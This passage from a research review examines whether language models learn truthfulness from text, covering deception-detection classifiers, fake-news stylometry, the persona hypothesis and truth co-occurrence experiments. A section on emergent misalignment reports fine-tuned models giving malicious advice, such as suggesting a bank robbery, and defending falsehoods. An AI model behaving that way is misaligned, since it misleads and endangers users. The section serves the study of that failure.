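Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing gives 50%. This figure may be much higher than DEFABEL's because most classifiers in the field are trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. They can then rely on accidental differences between its honest and deceptive texts. Only 24% of the models that Loconte and colleagues catalogued were tested on an independent dataset, which lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on average. In some earlier studies accuracy fell to chance, for example when a classifier trained on lies about opinions had to judge lies about intentions.

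The labels marking statements as honest or deceptive are often doubtful as well. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify. More often, researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply, even though people include true details in their lies and false ones in their honest accounts.

Single cues do much worse than the pooled classifiers. Loconte and colleagues convert the strength of a cue into an accuracy with the formula

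accuracy = Φ(*g*/2),

where *g* is the difference between the average truthful and the average deceptive text, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Single cues from word-counting programs have an average *g* of 0.26, which gives 55.2%. Verifiable detail has a *g* of 0.49, which gives 59.7%. Methods in which trained people code many features by hand reach about 70%, close to the pooled figure for computers. Replacing word counts with the text representations that neural networks learn adds only 1.5 points. Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

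More capable models don't seem to have found cues that people missed. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 700 statements from five datasets that ranged from hotel reviews to court testimony. In half the runs, the models could also retrieve passages from the main publications on one of seven theories of deception. They were right 54.5% of the time with this help and 54.6% without it, about the same as the human judges in Bond and DePaulo's review. The publications did affect how many statements the models judged truthful, which was 32% with those on the verifiability approach and 88% with those on Levine's own truth-default theory.

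Some 2026 results suggest that a weak signal of deception carries over between countries. In *DecepGPT* (2026), a system that learned from speakers in one of four countries (the United States, Germany, Vietnam and Bulgaria) averaged 57.7% on speakers from another, a relative loss of only about 5% compared with testing in the same country. But the system uses more than words, so wording alone may carry a weaker signal. Testing across datasets should become easier now that Borgese and colleagues have put 41 datasets, with 387,995 statements, into a common format. English accounts for 95.5% of the statements, so the archive will help less with testing transfer between languages.

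### False news and partisan news

A classifier that separates "fake" from "real" news might be detecting falsehood, an intent to deceive, or the conventions of a genre such as satire, tabloids or agency reports. To find out which, researchers have to vary one while keeping the others the same, as DEFABEL did for intent. Studies of news often give every article from a publisher the same label, which makes genre the easiest thing for a classifier to learn.

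*Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin et al., 2017) compared agency news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The unreliable outlets used more superlatives, hedges and personal pronouns, while the trusted ones gave more numbers. The pronouns suggest that genre played a part, since most theories of lying predict less use of "I". A classifier that sorted articles into the four types had an F1 score of about 0.91 on publishers it had seen in training, but 0.65 on new ones. (F1 combines the share of a category that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right, and 1 is perfect.) On individual statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the paper's models scored below 0.6 at separating the truer half of the scale from the falser half.

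*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast et al., 2018) tested separately whether writing style can reveal an article's genre and whether it can reveal falsehood. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked 1,627 articles from nine publishers, three mainstream, three far-left and three far-right. Style distinguished partisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well, with an F1 of 0.78, and satire from both with an F1 of 0.81. Left-wing and right-wing articles resembled each other in style more than either resembled the mainstream. But using style to find false articles gave an F1 of only 0.46.

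Even so, a reader who recognised a partisan style would have good reason to be wary, because 97% of the 299 articles that Potthast and colleagues counted as fake news came from partisan publishers. The reader still couldn't tell from the style which of the partisan articles were false.

Another way to keep genre constant is to study a single writer. *A Personal Model of Trumpery* (Van der Zee et al., 2022) found that the Donald Trump tweets fact-checkers had judged false differed predictably in wording from his other tweets. The differences may partly reflect what the tweets were about, and cues fitted to one man's habits may not work for anyone else.

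### Claims that give themselves away

Single claims are the hardest to judge by style because they contain so little of it. Yet some classifiers appear to identify false claims without using any evidence. FEVER, a widely used fact-checking dataset, contains about 185,000 claims that paid workers wrote by rephrasing or altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system is supposed to compare each claim with evidence from Wikipedia and decide whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient.

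In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster and colleagues (2019) gave a classifier claims without the evidence. It was still right about 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. One reason was that workers who had to write a false claim often just negated a true sentence, so phrases such as "did not" had become a sign of falsehood. Schuster and colleagues then wrote a balanced test set in which every claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so a model could not use the wording alone to tell whether a claim was supported. On this test set, the accuracy of a strong model that did have the evidence fell from about 86% to about 58%, which means that it had also relied heavily on the wording.

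Negation is a sign of falsehood in FEVER but of truth in TruthfulQA, so a model that learned this cue from one dataset would do badly on the other. In both datasets, the cue comes from the instructions given to the people who wrote the sentences.

Stylistic cues are even weaker in text written by language models. The theories of lying assume a human author who feels strain or guilt, or who lacks a memory of the events described. None of these need apply to a program that writes a false paragraph on request. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Tal Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined cases in which a language model completed or edited both legitimate and misleading articles. Detectors can often identify machine-written text, but in these cases its style was much the same whether the content was true or false.

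### How strong the wording signal is

We can compare these results using the likelihood ratio from the start of the report. A classifier that is right 74.4% of the time about both honest and deceptive texts has a ratio of 0.744/0.256, or about 2.9. Newman and colleagues' 58% accuracy on new experiments gives a ratio of about 1.4, close to that of the weak cue in the worked example. On DEFABEL the ratio can't be distinguished from 1.

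Even the highest of these would be of limited use for ordinary text, because most of it is honest. Suppose that 7% of 1,000 statements are lies, the share that Serota and colleagues found in everyday communication. The classifier with a ratio of 2.9 would catch 52 of the 70 lies, but it would also flag 238 honest statements, so 82% of the flagged statements would be honest. Similarly, Loconte and colleagues estimated an average accuracy of 83.6% in datasets where 90% of the texts belonged to one class, which is worse than the 90% they would get by always choosing the larger class.

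All of these ratios concern honesty. For factual accuracy, there is no good evidence of a general cue in the wording when genre and topic stay the same. The results of Rashkin and colleagues suggest that genre gives a stronger signal, which partly carries over to new publishers. A language model could use this signal without detecting lies, by learning that text in one style tends to come from more careful writers than text in another. But the signal can mislead the model, because a careless or dishonest writer can imitate the style of a careful one.

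## Can a model learn that some kinds of writer are more truthful?

If a certain style tends to come from careful writers, a model could use that style to judge their claims on subjects it has never seen them write about. Joshi and colleagues built their persona hypothesis on this idea. They define a persona as a group of writers who share features, such as style and reliability, that a model can infer from context.

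### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

The idea grew out of an argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) that predicting text well involves guessing something about its author. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who does believe it would believe.

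Andreas tested the argument on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one list of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and consists of ten statements that the author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

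That is about as good as anyone could do, assuming that the lists are equally long and don't overlap, and that each statement is one token. One time in 16, an O-type author will draw all five statements from the same list and so look like an A-type or B-type author. A perfect guesser would make no other mistakes, so it would be wrong about a sixteenth of a third of the articles, or about 2%.

The network could also imitate an author. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. But neither list in this world is true, so the network learned which statements tend to come from the same author, not which author is more truthful.

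### From authors to personas

Joshi and colleagues add the assumption that authors who are usually right have other things in common. They call any source of text an agent, whether a person or an organisation such as the BBC. Each agent has beliefs and a style, which together determine what it writes. No agent is right about everything, so a model can't learn the truth by copying just one. But it could learn to group agents that are similar. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, agree on many facts and both write formally.

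The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that a model infers from the context which cluster the writer belongs to, represents this in its activations, and continues the text as a member of that cluster would. The second is that it can do this only if the truthful agents in its training corpus share features.

The knuckle-cracking myth shows how this could help. Suppose that a quarter of the people who write about it are careful writers, 90% of whom deny the myth, and that only 10% of the others do. Overall, three in ten writers deny it, as in the earlier example. If the model gives probability *c* to the writer being careful, it should give the denial a probability of

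0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*).

Without clues about the writer, *c* is 0.25 and the model gives the denial a probability of 30%. If footnotes and a measured tone raise *c* to 0.8, that probability rises to 74%, even though most writers in the corpus repeat the myth. The model must have seen other careful writers discuss knuckles, but not necessarily this one. Joshi and colleagues accept that a model could not be truthful about matters on which its corpus contains no true statements.

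Andreas pointed out that the original TruthfulQA experiments already provided some evidence for this. GPT-3 scored highest, at 58%, when the prompt attributed the answers to a thoughtful "Professor Smith". It scored about 38% with an ordinary prompt and below 20% with one that contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions. However, the Professor Smith prompt also described the author's wish to be truthful, so it may have worked partly as an instruction.

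### Predicting whether Alpaca will answer truthfully

If a model infers a persona from context, it should be possible to predict from its activations, before it answers, whether the answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues tested this by probing Alpaca's activations on the question alone. The probe's F1 score peaked at about 65%, at layer 17. The score was no better than chance when the probe used only the opening instruction, which was the same for every question, and it rose as Alpaca processed more of the question. Probing the finished answer instead gave only slightly better results.

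The probe beat guessing within five of the six largest categories of question, so it can't have learned only that Alpaca knows more about some topics than others. It did better in some categories than in others, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that there may be many small clusters of truthful agents rather than one large one.

The effect is modest. Joshi and colleagues report that the probe was up to about 70% accurate, but always predicting an untruthful answer would have been right about 61% of the time, because Alpaca answered only about 39% of the questions truthfully. The questions all came from the same three researchers, so the probe can't have been telling reliable questioners from unreliable ones. Joshi and colleagues think it probably detected style or false assumptions in the questions.

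### Training on some truths and testing on others

In their second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca (trained it further on a small dataset) on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the other 164. Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate, so if training on the first question improves answers to the second, the model must have learned something more general. The researchers also trained a version on false answers. To check whether Alpaca merely needed practice at answering questions, they trained two control versions on the same number of ordinary questions from the datasets TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

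The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. Human judges marked the answers to TruthfulQA and to 83 questions about misconceptions, which come from another collection, BIG-bench. An automatic grader also marked the TruthfulQA answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
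| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Neither control made Alpaca more truthful, so practice doesn't explain the gain. Alpaca also became more truthful on whole categories of questions that Joshi and colleagues had left out of training. About 160 training questions worked as well as 650, which makes sense if the model already had a truthful persona and training only had to make the model use it.

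A simpler explanation is that Alpaca learned to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer in TruthfulQA is often some form of "no", and a model could apply that habit to any topic. The two control datasets don't rule this out, because they don't teach the same habit. The BIG-bench questions are a better test, but there the gain from training on true answers was only five percentage points, with a margin of error of about eleven points on each figure. The fall after training on false answers was 23 points. Outside TruthfulQA, then, the experiment gives good evidence that training on false answers makes a model less truthful, but not that training on true answers makes it more truthful.

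A later experiment adds to the suspicion that models pick up superficial patterns from these questions. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five small models, one on right answers from TruthfulQA and the other on wrong answers. Probes could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly, but they did little better than chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Fine-tuning also left a strong trace in the activations whatever the data contained, so a probe that seems to detect dishonesty may partly be detecting fine-tuning.

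### An arithmetic world with truthful and untruthful agents

Joshi and colleagues tested whether truthful writers must share features for a model to learn which writers are truthful. Researchers can't control those features on the web, so they built a small artificial setting where they could, and trained a four-layer model from scratch on text from it.

Every text in this world is an equation preceded by an agent's name. The equations use invented operators, each with two possible meanings. For example, one operator could mean "take the first two digits of *x* + *x*" or "add the last digit of *x* + *y* to the first two digits of *y*". If *x* is 57 and *y* is 86, the first meaning gives 11 and the second gives 89. Joshi and colleagues declared one meaning of each operator true and the other false. An agent who is truthful about an operator uses its true meaning at least 80% of the time, and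 an untruthful one uses it at most 20%.

The main experiment has seven agents, A to G, and four operators. In the training data, A, B and C use all four operators. D, E, F and G use only the first three, so the model has to predict how they would use the fourth. D is untruthful about all three operators it uses, G is truthful about all three, and E and F are in between.

In one version of this world, truthful agents form a cluster. A and B are truthful about every operator, and C is truthful about none. The training data contained no examples of D or G using the fourth operator, but on the other operators G behaved like A and B, and D behaved like C. After training, the model predicted that G would use the true meaning of the fourth operator and that D would use the false one.

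In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model still saw true answers for every operator, but no group of agents was truthful throughout. G's record was the same as before, yet the model now expected G to use the *false* meaning of the fourth operator. Joshi and colleagues explain that the agent most similar to G agreed with it on two operators but was untruthful about the fourth. So in both versions the model found similar agents and copied them, but this led to the truth only when agents who were truthful about one operator were also truthful about the others.

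Probes showed a similar pattern in worlds with four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. Each probe was trained on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, then tested on the other half. The probes scored higher, and their scores varied less between runs, when the truthful agents formed a cluster than when each agent was truthful about a different set of operators.

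Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model identifies the persona first and then computes one answer, or computes both answers and then picks one. They trained probes to read each answer from the model's last layer just before it replied. For the truthful agent G, the probes recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time. For the untruthful agent D, the figures were 93% and 96%. Probes for the answers to unrelated operators were right only about 46% to 48% and 24% to 25% of the time, so the model seems to have computed both answers before picking one. If large models do the same, that might explain why fine-tuning needs so few examples, since it would only have to change which answer the model picks.

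### What the arithmetic world leaves out

Every equation in the arithmetic world comes with its agent's name, but on the web a model usually has to infer the kind of writer from the text alone. Andreas's network inferred the type of author without labels, but there were only three types, and they wrote only lists of beliefs.

Joshi and colleagues also made the true and false meanings equally hard to compute, and made truthful agents truthful about nearly everything. Real expertise varies more by subject. A good physicist may hold odd views on nutrition, and a writer may keep a formal style on subjects they know little about. If most writers were like this, the web would resemble the second arithmetic world, in which the model was wrong about G.

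A more basic limit is that the model could not learn which meanings were true, because Joshi and colleagues chose them at random. If they had swapped all the labels, the equations in the first world would have looked much the same, but two agents would have been untruthful and one truthful. The model could learn that A and B belong together, but not that they are truthful. A deployed model needs something else, such as a prompt or post-training, to make it favour the truthful cluster.

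Joshi and colleagues say they don't know which features real models use to group writers, or whether those features are spurious. A formal tone, for example, would be spurious because it is easy to imitate. Models might also rely on a few statements that fact-checking sites have labelled true or false.

### Do false answers change a model's general character?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a broader version of the change that Joshi and colleagues saw in Alpaca. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a broader version of Joshi and colleagues' explanation. They propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.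 Bad training examples would then be evidence that the Assistant is a bad character. "Persona" now often means such a character rather than a cluster of writers. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), it means the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The resulting models were misaligned well beyond those fields. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They had trained it on activations from pretraining text, so the features it found probably date from pretraining.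 The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and reducing it in the misaligned models made them less so.

This supports the idea that models learn personas from text and that narrow training can bring one out, but not the idea that there is a single untruthful persona. Increasing the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it get more facts wrong. Increasing a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it get more facts wrong.

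All of these wrong answers came from a model that had been told to give them. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on poor answers that people had written to mathematics questions, under 1% of its replies were misaligned, as long as it stayed coherent. Honest mistakes may be weak evidence of a writer's character, and they are probably much more common in a training corpus than deliberately wrong answers.

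Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, looked more closely at this difference. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might put it afloat in the Gulf of Mexico. When the model was trained on mathematics answers, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. Wang and colleagues had found slightly less misalignment from obvious errors than from subtle ones, but they excluded absurd or satirical replies, which obvious errors tend to produce.

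Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then taught the model false versions of 12 recent events. They produced one set of answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and another by giving it a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed the instruction and the story before training, so the model being trained saw only questions and answers. For 11 of the 12 events, the answers based on the story caused less misalignment, and they usually left the model representing the false version as true.

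One interpretation is that the model learned to act like a liar from the first set and like a sincerely mistaken person from the second. If so, the trait that spreads to other subjects is honesty rather than accuracy. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the result to the conflict between what the model asserts and what it still represents as true. They also measured how strongly each set of answers activated the model's internal direction for dishonesty and found no clear difference, so this test gave no clear evidence that the model recognised a liar.

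Models can also imitate people who were sincerely wrong. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe on false statements those figures would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible "aether". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. By contrast, emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time.

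The historical role-play result is consistent with the arithmetic result, where the model still represented the true answer while answering as an untruthful agent. But if a model's activations still mark Victorian errors as false while it writes as a Victorian, its representation of truth can't simply be the persona it is currently using.

### Did the persona exist before the fine-tuning?

The persona hypothesis holds only if the clusters form in pretraining. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for them in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical replies twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. The difference in its activations between the two readings was similar across four unrelated subjects,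 with 657 times the overlap expected from random directions. About 82% of this shared difference lay outside the directions that represented style, so it wasn't just a difference in tone.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the model may have had no bad behaviour to generalise to other topics. The prompts also stated what kind of speaker the model was reading, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could work this out from the writing.

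Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so these directions could have formed then. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes it more plausible that they formed during pretraining. It tracked directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy and found that they changed most early in pretraining, though they continued to develop until the end.

Fine-tuned models don't always behave like one consistent character, though. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such training also makes a model's answers less stable when it is asked the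 same question repeatedly under the same persona, and proposes that the training damages the model's ability to keep to any character. Such damage alone probably wouldn't explain Alpaca's fall from 39% to 10%, because a model that had only become erratic would be unlikely to give false answers so consistently.

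## Do true statements cluster together, and does a model use that?

The persona hypothesis depends on truthful writers sharing features such as style. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025) asked whether a model could learn to represent truth without such features. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If so, the truth of one statement is evidence about the truth of the next, whatever their style. In their example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognised the first claim as false could therefore better predict the second.

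### A world of four tokens

To test whether clustering alone is enough, Ravfogel and colleagues built a world in which nothing else distinguishes true texts from false ones. Every text has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The tokens *x* and *x′* are subjects, such as "the capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and *y* and *y′* are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject *x* has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*).

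A hidden coin toss, *T*, determines whether a text is true. With probability *ρ*, the truth rate, *T* is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise *T* is 0, and the program that writes the texts picks both attributes at random from the full set.

The model isn't given *T*, but it can infer *T* from the first pair if it has learned the correct attribute of *x*. *T* must be 0 if *y* is wrong, and is almost certainly 1 if *y* is right, because a random pick from the 512 attributes in the main experiments would be right only one time in 512.

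### What the hidden bit is worth

Suppose that a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores *T*. When it predicts *y′*, its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of

*a* = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

and each wrong one a probability of

*b* = (1 − *ρ*)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of attributes. Its average loss, in bits, is then

−*a* log₂ *a* − (*n* − 1) *b* log₂ *b*.

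A model that has learned *T* has a lower loss. In a true text it can predict *y′* with certainty, so its loss is 0. In a false text all *n* attributes are equally likely, so its loss is log₂ *n*. Its average loss is therefore (1 − *ρ*) log₂ *n*.

When *n* is large, *a* is close to *ρ*, and the loss of the model that ignores *T* is close to

−*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) + (1 − *ρ*) log₂ *n*.

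The last term is the loss of the model that knows *T*. Subtracting it leaves the saving,

H₂(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*),

which is the binary entropy of *ρ*, or the average information in one toss of the coin. This makes sense because, with many attributes, a random one is almost never correct, so *y′* reveals *T*. A model that didn't already know *T* has to predict the coin toss as well as the attribute.

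The saving is largest when *ρ* is 0.5, at 1 bit per text. It falls to about 0.72 bits when *ρ* is 0.8 and about 0.08 bits when *ρ* is 0.99. When *ρ* is 0.99, access to *T* saves only about 0.01 bits on a true text but more than 6 bits on a false one, because the model without *T* gives the correct attribute a high probability. So more than four-fifths of the saving comes from the 1% of texts that are false. If most text is true, training rewards a model for tracking truth mainly on the few false texts.

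### How a small network can check a statement

Ravfogel and colleagues then studied how a network could compute *T*. They used a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). To predict the next token, it multiplies the vectors of the tokens so far by a learned matrix, averages the results and adds this average to the latest token's vector. It then normalises the sum, dividing it by its length, and converts it into probabilities.

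After training, the matrix treated subjects and attributes in opposite ways. For a subject *x*, it added the attribute that the network remembered for *x* and subtracted *x* itself. For an attribute *y*, it subtracted *y* and added the subject that *y* belongs to. Together, the two contributions are

−α₁*e*(*x*) + α₂*e*(*g*⁻¹(*y*)) + β₁*u*(*g*(*x*)) − β₂*u*(*y*).

Here *e* is the direction that represents a token as input, *u* is the direction that makes a token more likely as output, and *g*⁻¹(*y*) is the subject whose correct attribute is *y*. The four coefficients are positive.

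If *y* is correct, the remembered attribute matches the one in the text, and the two subjects also match. The positive and negative terms then cancel, completely if α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂. If *y* is wrong, all four terms remain. The squared length of the sum is therefore 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ smaller for a true pair than for a false one.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. After a true pair, the network divides the vector by a smaller number, so the rest of the vector grows, including the part that favours the correct attribute of *x′*. After a false pair, the prediction is flatter, and the network gives *g*(*x*) and *g*(*x′*) equal scores because nothing has cancelled the attribute it stored for the first subject.

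Normalisation also lets a linear probe tell true pairs from false ones. Suppose all four coefficients are 1. Once the network has read *x* and *y*, its vector also contains a marker for the position in the text, which has size 1 whether or not the pair is true. The whole vector has length √2 for true pairs and √3 for false ones. Normalisation therefore shrinks the marker to about 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, and a probe could separate them by this number alone.

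Before normalisation, a linear probe can't separate true pairs from false ones, because the network has only added up a contribution from each token. For example, swapping the attributes of the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome makes two false pairs, whose vectors have the same total as those of the true pairs. No weighted sum of a vector's entries can therefore score both true pairs above both false ones.

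Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in a slightly simpler version of the network, three large training steps are enough to produce this structure. It appears even when *ρ* is 1, so a network trained only on true texts can still separate them from false ones. But this worked only because they had fixed the network's attention, which determines how much weight it gives to each earlier token. When they let the network learn these weights with *ρ* at 1, it learned to ignore the first pair, and no separation appeared. The separation did appear when one text in a thousand was false.

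### Memorising first, checking later

The main experiments trained every part of the network, with *ρ* = 0.99. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts. It predicted the correct attribute on over 99% of true texts, but it was just as confident in the correct attribute on false texts, where *y′* was usually a different attribute.

Much later, at around 7,500 batches (nearly a million texts), a linear probe could suddenly distinguish true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct attribute after a false first pair. As the theory predicts, the probe worked only on activations taken after normalisation. The same two phases appeared with more layers, other numbers of facts and other truth rates below 1, although the second phase came later when false texts were rarer.

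The order makes sense because the network checks a statement by comparing it with what it has memorised. But it memorises whichever attribute most often follows a subject, so "true" here means only that a statement agrees with most of the training data. If seven in ten writers say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a network of this kind would presumably memorise the myth and treat a denial as false.

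Clustering could still help with such a myth in a richer world. If people who deny the myth mostly write pages whose other statements match what the model has memorized, the model could learn to predict the denial on pages like those, much as it could learn to predict it from careful writers. The four-token world can't test this, because every subject's correct attribute is also its most common one.

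### Tests on sentences and language models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as people's birthplaces and languages. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. Again the models memorised the facts first and separated true from false later, and by the end a probe on the last layer could tell them apart almost perfectly. Because the researchers built the clustering into the data, this shows that ordinary transformers can use it, but not that ordinary text contains it. They also trained each model on only one kind of fact, so no model could learn a signal of truth that covers both birthplaces and languages.

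Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model already trained on ordinary text, on sentences about the languages that people speak. The model gave the correct final word a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier could also separate true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the model's middle and later layers. The researchers then calculated the difference between the model's average activations for true and for false sentences. Adding three times that difference at layer 11 partly restored the probability of the correct word.

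The hypothesis predicts this drop, but there is another possible explanation. All the sentences were about languages, so the model may have treated the false ones as examples of a task, naming a wrong language. Large models can pick up such tasks quickly. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, and found that larger models often swapped the label of the next review too. Testing whether false sentences about capital cities make a model less accurate about languages would help to distinguish the two explanations.

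Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published copies from throughout its pretraining. They gave each copy statements from CounterFact, preceded by either true or false statements. The table shows how often each copy's first choice for the final word was correct, how much more uncertain it was after false context than after true context (measured as entropy), and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

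| Training step | First choice correct | Added uncertainty after false context | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The effect of false context kept growing after memorisation had slowed, which loosely resembles the second phase. But there was no sudden change, and the probe improved while the model was still memorising facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts appear throughout a real model's training. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. A deployed model may therefore represent truth differently from the small network.

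CounterFact also tests fairly simple facts, and models seem to improve much less steadily on statements that sound false but are true. Wen and colleagues tested copies of Olmo 3 models from different points in pretraining. They first gave each copy labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked it to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that had learned only which claims sound true would do badly on these.

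The models repeatedly switched between judging what is true and judging what sounds true, and later copies were not consistently better than earlier ones. Their scores on ordinary tests were stable over the same period, so general instability doesn't explain the switching. Pythia's steady progress on simple facts is therefore weak evidence that models get better at recognising misconceptions as training continues.

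### Do false statements cluster in real text?

The hypothesis is also a claim about text, which experiments on models cannot establish directly. For evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed MAVEN-Fact, a dataset of annotator-labelled events mentioned in articles. They kept 71,274 events labelled "certain-true" or "certain-false", from 2,913 articles. Of these events, 2.09% were certain-false. If the certain-false events were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. They concluded that false assertions tend to cluster in the same articles.

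"Certain-false", however, means that an event certainly did not happen according to the article, not that the article asserted something false. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, told annotators to judge this from the article alone, without outside knowledge. Typical clues are words such as "prevent" and "can not". In one of the paper's examples, a driver brakes and reverses the engine but is "unable to stop in time". The stop is a certain-false event because the driver didn't stop, yet the sentence may be accurate.

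The certain-false label would also miss most real falsehoods. If an article wrongly stated that the driver had stopped, annotators would label the stop certain-true. And an article could contain many certain-false events without a single error. So the analysis shows that events which articles say did not happen tend to appear together, but it doesn't show that false assertions do.

Differences in subject could easily produce this pattern. The texts are the introductions of English Wikipedia articles (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), though Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. About a third of the whole collection describes military conflicts. Other common subjects are hurricanes, attacks on civilians, concert tours and music festivals. An article about a foiled attack or a cancelled tour will naturally mention several things that did not happen.

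Even if the labels had marked false assertions, the clustering would be far weaker than in the four-token world, where both attributes in a text share the same *T*. Learning that one event was certain-false would raise the probability that another in the same article was also certain-false from about 2% to about 4%, a correlation of only about 0.02. By a rough calculation, knowing whether one event was certain-false would reduce a model's uncertainty about another by about 0.0003 bits. Perfect correlation would reduce it by about 0.15 bits, roughly 500 times as much. A page with many statements would provide more evidence, but the model would need to combine many weak clues.

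### Evidence from websites and conspiracy theories

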